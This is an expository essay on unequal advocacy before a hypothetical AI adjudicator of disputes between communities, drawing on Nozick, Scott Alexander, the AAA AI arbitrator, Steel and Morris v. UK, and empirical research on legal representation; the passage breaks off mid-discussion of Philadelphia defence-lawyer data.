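# Unequal advocacy before an AI adjudicator of disputes between communities

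## Communities, their advocates and a shared AI adjudicator

Unequal advocacy occurs when one party to a dispute has better help arguing its side than the other. It is an old worry about courts, where one side may have a large law firm and the other no lawyer at all. The same worry arises in a newer, so far hypothetical arrangement in which many communities, each living by its own values, agree on a few shared rules and have an AI system, the adjudicator, interpret those rules and settle the communities' disputes. Each community also has an advocate, made up of an AI system and any people who work with it, to argue its side. Some communities will be able to afford much better advocates than others. If the better advocate usually wins, the shared rules will in practice mean whatever the richest communities want them to mean.

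### Many communities under one framework

The arrangement comes from political philosophy. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) argues that no single society is best for everyone. He lists some three dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra and the Buddha, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for them all. He proposes a "framework for utopia" in which people join whatever community suits them and run it as they like, but may not impose their vision on anyone else.

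He also argues that nobody understands human beings well enough to design the right society from theory alone, so it is better to let people try many societies and see which ones fail. Much of that sorting happens because people leave. The right to leave therefore protects individual members and also lets people find out which communities are good.

The blogger Scott Alexander described a similar arrangement forty years later in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He imagines a wizard who reveals an unsettled chain of islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians start one, devotees of Ayn Rand another, and people who mainly want to lose weight start one where nobody may leave an open box of donuts in the doctors' lounge. A central government with few powers, UniGov, oversees them all. It stops communities from invading one another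 and prevents harm that crosses borders, such as carbon emissions. It also guarantees that anyone can leave, with a free ticket from a UniGov embassy, and every child attends a class about the other communities.

Both schemes need an enforcer. Voluntary membership means little if a community can stop its members from leaving, and few people would trust a community to judge whether it is doing so. Harm across borders also needs an outside judge, since the community that causes it and the one that suffers it will seldom agree on how bad it is. Nozick therefore gives a central authority the power to prevent invasions, enforce the right to leave, and adjudicate "in some reasonable fashion" the conflicts that communities cannot settle peacefully.

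He leaves the form of the authority open, and he sets aside the problem of controlling it because he has nothing special to add to the standard literature on federations and checks and balances. He also does not assume that there are shared principles precise enough to give a clear answer in every case. If the principles do not settle every case, someone will have to interpret them repeatedly, and people will argue before that interpreter.

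Theorists disagree about how much power the enforcer would need. Nozick held that his framework is equivalent to the minimal state, which only protects people from force, theft and fraud. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas denies this, as the blog Natural Rights Libertarian reports in *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*. Alexander's version also gives reason to doubt the equivalence. He describes UniGov as a night watchman apart from its work on children and taxes, but those are large exceptions, and each gives communities more to litigate.

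The reasons for using an AI adjudicator are partly cost and speed, and partly neutrality. Alexander argues that peace between rival philosophies holds only under a principle that doesn't look like one philosophy judging the others. Unlike a human judge, an AI system has no home community, but it does have developers and training data, and a community that distrusts those will not think it neutral.

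Neither Nozick nor Alexander works out how an AI enforcer would handle unequal advocates. Nozick doesn't specify a procedure, and Alexander's UniGov seems simply to know who is in the right. Evidence on the question has to come from human courts, where researchers have often studied unequal lawyers, and from experiments with current AI models as judges and debaters. Applying either kind of evidence to disputes between communities requires extrapolation, in some places a lot of it.

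### Harbour and Hillside

In a hypothetical dispute, one of the shared rules is that no community may prevent a member from leaving. Harbour, a large community with a lot of computing power, makes members who leave repay the cost of their education. Hillside, a small community, objects that this charge prevents people from leaving and so breaks the rule.

Nozick and Alexander both discuss similar disputes. One of Nozick's hard cases is a person whose community paid for his education on the explicit agreement that he would use his skills at home. Nozick leaves the case unresolved, remarking that the principles will be complicated. Alexander worries about families who move to a community with heavy taxes and excellent schools, then leave once their children have grown up. He tentatively suggests that UniGov would make them pay higher taxes even in their new homes, perhaps to the old community,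 or to UniGov itself where paying the old community would be objectionable. Yet in the same essay, UniGov responds with overwhelming force to the slightest coercion against anyone who wants to leave. Harbour's advocate could quote the passage on taxes, and Hillside's the passage on coercion.

Harbour argues that a debt does not stop members from leaving, since anyone who pays may go, and that Nozick himself allowed people to bind themselves by contract. Hillside can answer that most of the schooling went to children, who agreed to nothing, and that a debt no young adult can pay keeps people in as well as a fence does. It can also cite Alexander's concession that few people leave real countries even where borders are open, because of their property, friends, family and work, and add that a charge makes leaving harder still.

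Suppose that Hillside has the better case. With equally good advocates, Hillside would win twice for every time that Harbour won. Those odds are the merits ratio, here 2, which gives Hillside a two in three probability of winning. But Harbour has the better advocate. If the two cases were equally good, Harbour would win four times for every loss, so the advocacy ratio is 4, which gives Harbour a four in five probability of winning. A simple formula can combine the two ratios into a forecast of the verdict.

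Nobody in a real dispute has these numbers in advance. The merits ratio is especially hard to observe, because real hearings always involve advocates. But it defines what "the better case" means here. Hillside could be wrong about the rule, which is open to argument, but it would win an even contest more often than not.

### Where the advantage comes from

Harbour's edge could come from a stronger advocate, better evidence or a more persuasive framing. A stronger advocate might be a more capable model with more computing time, which criticizes and redrafts Harbour's brief a thousand times while Hillside's advocate writes three drafts. Better evidence might be Harbour's records of everyone who ever left and what they paid, against Hillside's handful of personal stories. Harbour can also make the same charge sound fairer by calling it "repaying a student loan" where Hillside calls it "an exit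 fee".

In practice these overlap, since a strong advocate also finds more evidence and chooses better words, but they are worth separating because they are not equally suspect. If Harbour's records do show that most leavers paid without hardship, the adjudicator ought to know it. Such evidence belongs to the merits, because an equally good advocate on either side would have brought it to light. The problem arises when equally good evidence for Hillside exists but Hillside could not afford to collect it. The gap in the record then looks like a weakness in Hillside's case, although it results from weaker advocacy. Framing differs from evidence because calling the charge a loan adds no facts, though it may point to a comparison that deserves an answer. When a better advocate ought to win is a question of fairness that needs separate treatment.

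### One ruling, or a rule for everyone

The adjudicator may rule on a single dispute, deciding that these former members of Harbour owe nothing. Or it may interpret the shared rule, deciding that a charge for past schooling counts as preventing a member from leaving, whichever community imposes it.

The ruling affects Harbour, Hillside and some leavers, but the interpretation binds every community under the framework. That includes communities that fund their schools the same way but did not know about the case and had no advocate in the hearing. If Harbour's advocate had won on the interpretation instead, people wanting to leave those communities would face charges because of an argument they had no chance to answer.

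The same gap between advocates does more damage when the adjudicator interprets than when it only rules, because a mistaken ruling costs one set of people money, while a mistaken interpretation is repeated in each later case until somebody overturns it. A community like Harbour therefore has reason to spend far more on arguing over the wording of the decision than the sum in dispute would justify.

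The adjudicator's interpretations need not always apply to everyone at once. Nozick did not want the details of his framework fixed permanently, and he suggested that different sections of a country might try slightly different versions and adjust as they saw how the others worked out. An adjudicator could likewise apply a contested reading only to the parties, or to one region, until other communities had been able to argue against it. The drawback is that a member's freedom to leave would depend for a while on where he lived.

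### What AI adjudicators do today

AI systems already help decide real disputes, though on a much smaller scale than this. Most courts still avoid AI-based decisions, as Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy report in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, although some judges use the tools on their own initiative. Private arbitration, in which the parties agree to have a neutral outsider decide instead of a court, has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit provider, announced in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) that it was opening an "AI arbitrator" to two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, without live witnesses.

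The association trained the system on more than 1,500 annotated construction awards, according to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), and runs it under a separate rulebook. Both sides must opt in. They exchange written submissions in cycles of ten business days, and there is no hearing. The system summarises the claims and evidence, and each party may correct the summary. The system also selects a human arbitrator from the association's roster, whom either side may reject, and drafts an award that cites the record. The parties do not see that draft, according to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025). The human arbitrator may revise it, and *Introducing the AAA® AI Arbitrator* (2026) stresses that the award becomes final only when that person signs and issues it.

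The signature's value depends on how carefully the signer reviews the decision. The association had not yet published firm guidance on that when Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* appeared. Fulya Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, points to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it contains errors, and warns that arbitrators could end up reviewing a decision that the machine has in effect already made. The signature may also matter legally. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government for *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that it is questionable whether American federal law would make a purely AI award enforceable. An early lawsuit over an arbitrator's alleged use of ChatGPT, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, ended in December 2025 without resolving the issue because the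 court found that it had no jurisdiction.

The association's tool differs greatly from an adjudicator for Harbour and Hillside. Parties choose to use it, but a guarantee of exit cannot be opt-in, because Harbour would decline. Its awards settle single disputes and do not set an interpretation for the whole building trade. Even so, Gorer notes that a system may reproduce the tendencies of the awards used to train it, which would give past winners some influence over later cases without anyone declaring a precedent. The association does not yet consider the tool suitable for complex or subjective cases, and deciding what counts as preventing someone from leaving is surely both.

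The resemblance is close in one respect. The system works only from the submissions and its training, so the party that writes better submissions shapes what it works on. The law firm Dechert (2026), in *Arbitration*, advises parties to make their papers easy for an AI to read, with clear headings, exhibits in a logical order and concise position statements. It also mentions the association's Resolution Simulator, a separate tool that applies the same AI reasoning to one party's papers and returns a non-binding decision. A party can thus learn how the AI responds to an argument before the other side has seen it. Either side may do this, and one or two trial runs may be enough for a construction firm. But if an adjudicator between communities came with such a simulator, Harbour could run thousands of trials, changing a phrase each time, while Hillside paid for a handful.

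## When a better advocate should win and when not

### Hearing both sides

Harbour's advocate could never sway a judge who ignored all argument, but nobody would want such a judge. Courts recognise a duty to hear both sides before deciding (*audi alteram partem*). Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* that this duty means little unless the judge is open to persuasion. A judge who has settled the question before one party speaks can't give that party a fair hearing, even if he listens patiently.

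Lawyers now usually treat a hearing as something the judge owes each party. The maxim in its classical form also meant that a judge who has heard everyone is more likely to get the answer right. Both reasons apply to an adjudicator between communities. Hillside would deserve a hearing even if the adjudicator already knew the answer. A weak presentation by Hillside also harms every community the ruling will bind, because it makes a wrong answer more likely.

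Suttle and Lillis also describe the opposite failure, a judge who agrees with whichever advocate is most convincing. A designer can't aim for zero influence, because the purpose of a hearing is to let advocacy have some influence on the judge. The designer has to say which influence is unfair.

### New points and better wording

Suppose the adjudicator has not considered that most of Harbour's schooling went to children, who agreed to nothing. If Hillside's advocate points this out, the adjudicator has a new reason, which can improve its ruling. Harbour's phrase "repaying a student loan" adds no facts. If it changes the verdict, it does so without giving the adjudicator a new reason, and the same technique would have worked just as well for a side that was in the wrong.

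The boundary is less neat in practice. A clear brief lets a judge follow a valid argument that a muddled one would bury, so clarity can help as much as a new point. The loan label also hints at a real argument, since many people repay loans for their education and few would say that the debt holds them prisoner. The adjudicator can make Harbour state that comparison openly and let Hillside answer that student borrowers usually sign as adults, while Harbour's pupils signed nothing. If the label still changes the verdict after that, the effect comes from the wording rather than the argument. Suttle and Lillis have run experiments that separate legal content from rhetorical form when the judge is an AI model.

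### Three standards

One possible standard is that the verdict should not change when the advocates swap sides. Harbour's advocate, with its computing budget, argues for Hillside, and Hillside's argues for Harbour, on the same facts. The provisional assumption here is that the merits ratio and the advocacy ratio multiply. In the original hearing, Hillside's odds of two to one on the merits, divided by Harbour's advantage of four, become one to two, so Hillside wins a third of the time. After the swap its odds are eight to one, and it wins eight times in nine. The verdict must therefore depend on who has which advocate in more than half of such pairs of hearings.

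That is a bad failure, but passing the test is not enough. An adjudicator that always ruled for the community whose name came first alphabetically would pass while ruling for Harbour every time.

A different standard is that each side should have a fair chance to present its case. It applies to the hearing, not the verdict. Hillside had an advocate that read and answered Harbour's brief, but Hillside couldn't afford to collect much evidence. Whether that counts as a fair chance depends on how much disadvantage is acceptable, which human rights courts have had to decide.

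The remaining standard is accuracy, meaning that the ruling should be right as often as possible. Hillside has the better case, so a verdict for Hillside counts as right. The adjudicator is right two times in three with equal advocates, but only one time in three when Harbour has the stronger advocate. Accuracy would be highest if Hillside had the stronger advocate, but nobody can arrange that without already knowing who should win. If the stronger advocate is equally likely to be on either side, the adjudicator is right about 61% of the time, against 67% with equal advocates, which is a fairly small loss on average. The loss is much worse for Hillside if Harbour has the stronger advocate every time.

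These figures assume that a strong advocate helps a good case and a bad one equally. The article *Leveling Down Legal Resources* challenges that assumption in reply to the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who argued in 1988 for holding down the legal resources of the rich in civil cases. Its example is a court that decides 80% of cases correctly when the parties have equal resources. Rich parties deserve to win half of their cases against poor ones, and they do win half, with some errors in each direction. Better lawyers then raise their share to 60%. If all the extra wins come from cases they should have lost, the court's accuracy falls to 70%. If the extra wins all come from cases they would otherwise have wrongly lost, accuracy rises to 90%, even though the rich win just as often.

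The article finds the benign version more plausible, because tricking a court usually means fabricating evidence, which is illegal and not what people normally mean by spending more on lawyers. That seems too generous, since an advocate can mislead a court legally, for example by calling an exit fee a loan or putting an awkward figure in an appendix. But the article is right that a gap in win rates does not by itself show that rulings have become less accurate. To tell whether they have, one has to find out which cases the extra wins came from.

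### Steel and Morris

In European human rights law, the fair-chance standard is called equality of arms. A well-known case about it is *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005), decided by the European Court of Human Rights. Helen Steel was a part-time bar worker earning about £65 a week, and David Morris was an unemployed single father. Both belonged to London Greenpeace, a small group unconnected to Greenpeace International. In 1986 the group produced a leaflet called "What's wrong with McDonald's?". McDonald's hired seven private investigators to infiltrate the group, then sued Steel and Morris for libel, claiming up to £100,000.

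When McDonald's sued Steel and Morris for defamation over a leaflet on nutrition, cancer, rainforests, animal welfare and wages, English law presumed that the defamatory statements were false, so the defendants had to prove them true. Legal aid (public funding for a lawyer) did not cover defamation. Steel and Morris raised about £40,000 in donations, and volunteer lawyers drafted their initial pleadings and appeared at a few hearings, but they argued most of the case themselves. McDonald's had senior and junior barristers with experience in libel, and the British government mentioned an estimate that the company had spent more than £10 million on the case.

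The trial was the longest in English legal history, with 313 court days, 130 witnesses in person and about 40,000 pages of documents. The defendants could not afford daily transcripts. On one interim appeal they dropped six of their seven grounds, wrongly believing that they could raise them again later. Even so, they persuaded the judge that McDonald's exploited children through its advertising and was responsible for cruelty to some of the animals it used, though he found many of the other allegations false. After an appeal, Steel owed £36,000 and Morris £40,000.

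The Strasbourg court held unanimously that the denial of legal aid had deprived the defendants of an effective opportunity to present their case and contributed to an "unacceptable inequality of arms". It also found a breach of their freedom of expression. The British government had stressed the help the defendants got from the judges. The trial judge rephrased their questions to witnesses and relaxed the formalities, and the Court of Appeal did its own research. The Strasbourg court held that in a case this complex, such help was no substitute for sustained representation by an experienced lawyer. That is a reason to doubt that a patient adjudicator can make up for a weak advocate, although an AI adjudicator could do far more research than a panel of judges.

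The court requires only that each party have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without a "substantial disadvantage" against the opponent, not total equality. It later repeated this standard in *Avicola Vulcanesti S.A.* Whether a party needs legal aid depends on the stakes, the complexity of the case and the party's own ability. The court had earlier found that John McVicar, an experienced journalist, did not need legal aid in a libel case where he had to prove one main allegation in a trial of about two weeks. The Strasbourg judges also did not find that lawyers would have won the case for Steel and Morris. They called the damages award disproportionate but left it in place, and ordered Britain to compensate the pair.

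Equality of arms is therefore a standard for hearings and does not guarantee correct rulings. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide to fair trials, the right covers only procedural fairness and protects winners as well as losers. The guide also notes that several parties arguing the same view do not necessarily put their opponent at a substantial disadvantage. If ten communities that fund their schools the way Harbour does filed briefs supporting it, Hillside might have no complaint on that ground.

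A court applying the Strasbourg test could easily find the hearing fair to Hillside, even though Harbour's advocate has cut Hillside's chance of winning from two thirds to one third. The stakes are high, since the case concerns whether people can leave, and the question is hard. But Hillside has an advocate throughout, whereas Steel and Morris faced every hearing on the truth of the leaflet alone. Equality of arms protects parties who can barely take part, so it does little for a party whose competent advocate keeps losing to a brilliant one.

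### When only one side finds the decisive point

The three standards can also conflict. Suppose Harbour's advocate, on its eight-hundredth pass through the framework's founding documents, finds a clause that permits communities to collect debts for services already received. The clause is genuine and decides the case for Harbour. Hillside's cheaper advocate would never have found it, whichever side it represented.

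The verdict now fails the swap test, because Harbour would have lost without its advocate. But the verdict is accurate, and it would be absurd for the adjudicator to disregard a real clause just because a rich community found it. Hillside also has a fair chance if the adjudicator gives it time to reply, perhaps by arguing that a child doesn't ask for services.

In the reverse situation, the clause favours Hillside and Hillside's advocate misses it. The verdict for Harbour again fails the swap test, but this time it is wrong. A failed swap test therefore shows that the advocates affected the verdict, but not which verdict to prefer. In both situations, the sensible response is to get the missing point into the record and let both sides argue about it. Giving both communities a cheap advocate would satisfy the swap test, but neither advocate would find the clause.

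For that reason, the advocates' skill matters as well as their equality. The merits ratio can depend on it, since two modest advocates might leave Hillside ahead where two excellent ones would find the clause that favours Harbour. Agmon (2020), in *Undercutting Justice*, sets two conditions for legal representation, equality between the parties and a sufficient level for each. Equality alone would allow two hopeless advocates, and sufficiency alone would allow Harbour's four-to-one advantage over a competent opponent.

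Some doubt that the inequality matters once the poorer side has enough. Gilles and Friedman, reviewing Wilmot-Smith's book *Equal Justice*, say he has to show that inequality does harm beyond that of having too little. The clause suggests one such harm. Harbour's advocate searches for true points that favour Harbour and has no reason to look for those that favour Hillside. Each ruling may be right on its own record, but over many cases the adjudicator learns nearly every true point that helps rich communities and only some of those that help poor ones. Its interpretation of the shared rules would then favour the rich, even if no advocate said anything false.

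### Who already speaks in the accepted style

Framing raises a further problem, because someone has to decide what counts as a good argument. "Against Deliberation" (Sanders 1997) criticises deliberation, the practice of settling disagreements by offering reasons to fellow citizens. Lynn Sanders's objection, which Scudder (2015) summarises with a similar one by the philosopher Iris Marion Young, is that a rule admitting only rational argument favours people who already hold power, including white men, and shuts out groups that communicate in other ways, such as emotional speech or rhetoric. Sanders would make room for testimony, in which people describe their own experience in their own words. Young defends storytelling and rhetoric, partly because they can explain a need to listeners who have never felt it.

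An adjudicator that learned from legal and academic writing may well find Harbour's table of leavers and their payments more impressive than Hillside's personal stories. But the table covers only people who left. It leaves out a woman who stayed in Harbour for eleven years because she couldn't face the debt, and her story is direct evidence on the question in dispute. So an adjudicator that prefers the accepted style can judge less accurately, as well as show less respect to people who argue in other ways.

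Deliberative theorists have good replies. John Dryzek, whom Scudder cites on how rational argument can coerce and exclude, would admit testimony, stories and rhetoric if they coerce no one and the speaker can connect the particular experience to something more general. The woman's story easily meets these conditions, since it implies that others may have stayed for the same reason. Another reply is that a duty to give reasons also constrains the powerful. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* opens with George W. Bush's administration recognising, before the Iraq war, that it had to justify its decision to Americans and to the world. Without such a duty, the weaker side has even less to appeal to. But the administration's central claim, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, turned out to be false, so a powerful party can give many reasons and still mislead.

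Dryzek's answer seems right for an adjudicator, which has to give reasons for its rulings anyway. AI advocates should make it easier to apply, since even a cheap one can turn a story into an explicit claim about why people stay. The risk is that the claim leaves out part of the story. A right to correct the adjudicator's summary, like the one in the American Arbitration Association's tool, would help Hillside.

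The adjudicator will still exclude some arguments. If a religious community cited scripture to defend an exit charge, the adjudicator could treat the scripture as evidence of why members accept the charge. It couldn't let the scripture settle what the shared rule means, because the rule also binds communities that don't believe in that scripture.

### Rules without a single right reading

Accuracy is a clear goal only where there is a right answer. *Leveling Down Legal Resources* and the writers it criticises treat trials as what John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice, in which a correct result exists independently of the procedure and the procedure sometimes misses it. That describes some of the issues between Harbour and Hillside, such as whether most leavers paid without hardship.

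Whether a debt "prevents" someone from leaving is what Suttle and Lillis call a hard legal question, one on which competent experts are likely to disagree, so there is no uncontroversial answer to check a ruling against. On easy questions, they expect a competent judge to reach the same answer whatever the advocates argue, so a judge who can be talked out of the right answer is a bad judge. On a hard question, a judge should be open to persuasion, and it is less obvious when persuasion has gone too far.

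One could define the accurate reading of a hard rule as the one that would usually win a hearing between equally good advocates, which is how the merits ratio identifies the better case. Accuracy then depends on a fair hearing, so Harbour can't defend an unequal hearing by saying that it produced the correct reading. The definition also changes Hillside's complaint. If both readings are defensible, losing an even contest is no injustice, but Hillside was entitled to a two-in-three chance of winning and got one in three. The definition has limits, since a reading that let Harbour lock its gates would be wrong however often it won.

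An adjudicator could therefore treat questions of fact differently from questions of contested interpretation. On questions of fact, accuracy should come first, and a true point should count no matter who found it. On contested interpretation, a failed swap test should carry more weight, as a reason to rehear the question before the interpretation binds anyone else. On both, each side should have at least a fair chance to be heard.

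### Better reasons or a better advocate

Harbour also objects that it may argue better because it has better reasons. Good arguments are easier to write when the facts are on your side, and a community with a bad case will file an awkward brief however much it spends. If the adjudicator treats every strong brief as a sign of unfair advantage, it will penalize communities that have good cases.

The objection is sound for a single brief, since nobody can tell from Harbour's submission how much of its strength comes from the case and how much from the advocate. The swap test helps because reasons stay with the case when the advocates change sides. If Harbour's reasons are better, Hillside's advocate will also argue well when it speaks for Harbour. Any advantage that disappears after the swap came from the advocate. The separation is imperfect, since Harbour's advocate may know things about life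 in Harbour that an outsider would take a long time to learn.

On a more ambitious version of the objection, a community's wealth might count as some evidence that its reasons are good. Nozick hoped that people would leave bad communities, so a large and prosperous one is presumably doing something right. But a thriving community can still misread the rule on exit, and this dispute is about a charge that makes it expensive to leave Harbour. If Harbour is large partly because its members can't afford to go, then its size and some of the money for its advocate may come from the practice Hillside is challenging.

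## What unequal representation does in human courts

Harbour's advocacy ratio of four is invented. Researchers have compared strong and weak parties in human courts for about fifty years, and their results give a rough idea of how much a better advocate helps.

### Repeat players and one-shotters

Much of this research builds on *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), by the legal scholar Marc Galanter. Galanter asked how courts that apply their rules impartially could still favour the rich, and he warned that his answers were conjectures. Spouses in a divorce, people injured in car accidents and most criminal defendants rarely go to court, and he called them one-shotters. Insurance companies, prosecutors and lenders fight many similar cases, and he called them repeat players. He meant these as the two ends of a scale. A typical one-shotter has a claim that is very large relative to his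 means, or so small that enforcing it would cost more than it would bring in. The ideal repeat player has little at stake in any one case and enough money to pursue its long-term interests.

Galanter lists nine advantages of repeat players, and several of them exist before any dispute begins. A repeat player writes the standard contract, demands the security deposit and keeps its records with the next lawsuit in mind. It has ready access to specialists and spreads their cost over many cases. It has a reputation to protect, which makes its threats in bargaining credible. An insurer with a thousand claims can also risk losing some of them to do better overall, while an injured person with one claim has to avoid the worst outcome.

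Knowing the officials is another advantage. Galanter quotes an account of a small claims court whose clerk scheduled cases so that one or two of the big creditors came each day. The clerk came to know their representatives, and because he knew them and not the debtors, he tended to be more receptive to the creditors' version of events.

The remaining advantages concern the rules themselves. Repeat players can lobby and litigate for rules they like. They are better at guessing which rules will change what people do, and they can pay to have the useful ones put into practice. A one-shotter cares about the tangible result of a case, such as who pays, but a repeat player can give up money in one case for a rule that will help it in many later ones. It therefore settles cases that might produce a bad rule and fights those that might produce a good one. Precedent then comes to favor repeat players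 even if judges decide every case that reaches them without bias.

Galanter's best example comes from a study of American car manufacturers, whose dealers could sue them under a federal law on good faith. A dealer who had lost his franchise wanted money, while the manufacturers wanted guidelines for their staff. It could therefore be worth their while to spend, say, $40,000 on lawyers in a case they could have settled for $10,000. They could settle the cases where the facts favoured the dealer and fight the rest, which led to a run of decisions in their favour.

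Harbour could do the same. It could quietly forgive the debt of the woman who stayed eleven years because she couldn't face paying it, and wait for a leaver who signed as an adult and now earns a high salary. The adjudicator would then interpret the shared rule for the first time in a case whose facts suit Harbour best.

Galanter distinguished repeat players from the rich. A destitute alcoholic whom the police arrest again and again is a repeat player with almost none of the advantages, and a wealthy person on trial for the first time is a one-shotter. One-shotters also have an advantage, since they expect no further dealings with the opponent and can fight without fear of reprisals. Large organisations do not always act in their own interest. Some insurers litigate big claims that they ought to settle, because the employee who approved the settlement would suffer for it.

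### Who wins on appeal

Most tests of Galanter's ideas use appeal courts, whose published opinions are easy to collect. In *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987) sampled 5,904 opinions from sixteen American state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970. They classified the parties by their likely resources and asked whether the stronger party won more often.

They did not think the answer was obvious. Stronger parties can hire experienced lawyers and pay for more research, and American law protects property and contracts. But many of the judges had stood for election and might sympathise with the underdog, and the law had been moving towards protecting workers, debtors and consumers for much of the century. A weaker party also has more at stake in its one case, so it may spend its money more carefully and bring fewer hopeless appeals.

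Stronger parties won more often, but Wheeler and colleagues describe the advantage as "rather small". It was largest for the bigger units of government, and it appeared in different periods, in different types of case and with different kinds of legal representation.

The sixteen courts upheld the lower court in about 60% of cases, so a party that mostly defends earlier victories will win about 60% of the time without being any more persuasive than its opponents. One therefore has to compare each party's record both when it appeals and when it defends against an appeal. Galanter cites such figures for the American federal government in the Supreme Court, where the party that appeals usually wins. The government won about 70% of the appeals it brought and 56% of those brought against it, although appellants in that court normally won about two-thirds of the time.

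These percentages correspond to odds of about 2.3 to 1 and 1.3 to 1. If bringing an appeal multiplies a party's odds by some factor and defending one divides them by the same factor, the factor cancels when the two odds are multiplied. The square root of the product, about 1.7, is the government's edge over its opponents in an appeal that favours neither side. That is less than half of Harbour's four, and not all of it comes from advocacy. The government appealed only a tenth of the defeats it could have appealed, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs, so the government was bringing better cases.

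The gap looks larger in the federal courts of appeals, one level below the Supreme Court. In *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?*, Songer, Sheehan and Haire extended earlier work by Songer and Sheehan to cover 1925 to 1988 and found that repeat players with strong organisations were much more likely to win than one-shotters with few resources.

These studies mostly infer a party's strength from its type, treating the federal government as stronger than a corporation and a corporation as stronger than a person. This does little to explain why stronger parties win. Szmer, Songer and Bowie (2016), in *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, therefore collected information on the lawyers, including where they had studied and how many earlier cases they had in those courts. They also interviewed more than 60 of the judges. Almost none knew the academic theory, but many gave explanations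 similar to it when asked who won and why. One said that the government "almost always has a good lawyer", while the quality of other lawyers varied a lot.

The records largely support the judges' view. Federal lawyers who argued in person had a median of 19 earlier cases in the courts of appeals, against 5 for the lawyers of large corporations. But more than a tenth of the corporate lawyers had more experience than the median federal lawyer. Szmer and colleagues concluded that repeat players hire better lawyers, and that these lawyers contribute to their success independently of their other advantages. Parties other than the federal government also benefited, but less. Differences in judges' political views did not explain the pattern.

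The advantage of richer parties disappears in some courts. Sheehan, Mishler and Songer reported in 1992 that the justices' ideology explained who won in the US Supreme Court far better than the parties' resources did. Stacia Haynie (1994) found that poorer parties did better in the Philippine Supreme Court. Brace and Hall, in *"Haves" Versus "Have Nots" in State Supreme Courts*, examined all 6,750 cases that American state supreme courts decided in 1996 and concluded that a court's circumstances strongly affect its treatment of unequal parties. Richer parties therefore have no standard advantage that one could assume in another court, let alone before an AI adjudicator.

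### Why win rates mislead

Win rates cover only the disputes that reach a decision, and the parties choose which ones do. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explain the consequences in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Trials are expensive, so two parties who expect roughly the same result will usually settle on terms that reflect it. They go to trial when they disagree about who will win, which happens mostly in close cases. If both sides have the same amount at stake, plaintiffs will win about half of the trials, almost regardless of whether the law favours them.

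Suppose Harbour has a hundred disputes with smaller communities. In sixty, both sides expect Harbour to win, partly because of its advocate, and the smaller community gives up. In twenty, both sides expect Harbour to lose, and Harbour pays. The other twenty are close and go to a hearing, and Harbour wins ten of them. Harbour gets its way in seventy of the hundred disputes, but someone who studied only the adjudicator's decisions would see it win half of its hearings and might conclude that its expensive advocate makes no difference.

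The error can also run in the other direction. If Harbour pays to avoid a hearing in five of the close cases it would have lost, it wins ten hearings out of fifteen. Its win rate rises to two-thirds, although its advocate is no more persuasive.

Rich parties may also have better cases. Galanter cites a study of 7,900 civil cases in three cities. Businesses and government bodies were the plaintiffs in nearly six in ten of them, and they won more often and lost less often than individual plaintiffs did. But a lender that sues over an unpaid loan usually has a signed contract and a record of missed payments, and would probably win even with a mediocre lawyer. Good lawyers can also choose clients with strong cases, which makes the lawyers look better than they are. To find out what the lawyer adds, researchers need cases in which something unrelated to the merits decides who gets the better lawyer.

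### When chance assigns the lawyer

Carroll Seron and colleagues ran such an experiment in New York City's housing court, which they reported in *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (2001). They recruited 268 low-income tenants who faced eviction and had no lawyer, and offered a lawyer to a randomly chosen half. The court entered a final judgment against 51% of the tenants without a lawyer and 22% of those with one. The odds of avoiding a judgment were about 0.96 without a lawyer and 3.55 with one, so having a lawyer multiplied the odds by about 3.7, which is close to Harbour's advocacy ratio.

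That comparison is between having a lawyer and having none, but Hillside has an advocate. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) comes closer to Hillside's situation. It reports a trial in a Massachusetts district court involving 129 households facing eviction. All of them had access to limited help, such as instruction in filling out the court forms, and legal aid lawyers offered full representation to a randomly chosen group. About two-thirds of that group kept their homes, against about a third of the rest. These rounded figures imply an odds ratio of roughly four. Even if the true ratio is nearer to three, the offer of full representation helped much more than limited help alone.

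The same researchers ran a similar trial with 184 households in a Massachusetts housing court and found that offering full representation had no clear benefit over limited help. The two trials had similar clients and law but different courts and legal aid lawyers, and the lawyers in the district court were more confrontational. The researchers could not establish which difference mattered.

Another null result came from appeals over unemployment benefits. In *Randomized Evidence in Legal Assistance* (2012), Greiner and Pattanayak studied 207 people who had asked a student legal clinic at Harvard for help. The clinic offered representation to some of them at random. About 76% of that group won, compared with 72% of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. The offer also delayed the decisions, which is costly for someone waiting for benefits.

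This result has two good explanations, and neither implies that lawyers are useless. About half of the people whom the clinic turned away found representation elsewhere, which shrinks any measured effect. The judges in these hearings also question claimants and look for relevant facts, so a claimant who doesn't know what to say may still get the point across. In addition, the sample was only about 200 people, so chance alone could hide a real difference of ten percentage points.

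Nearly all of these trials compare much help with little or none, but two studies of criminal defence compare lawyers with other lawyers. In Philadelphia, the courts sent every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the public defenders' association and appointed private lawyers for the others. James Anderson and Paul Heaton used this rotation to compare the two groups in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012). The public defenders' clients had a 19% lower murder conviction rate, a 62% lower probability of a life sentence, and a 24% shorter expected time in prison.

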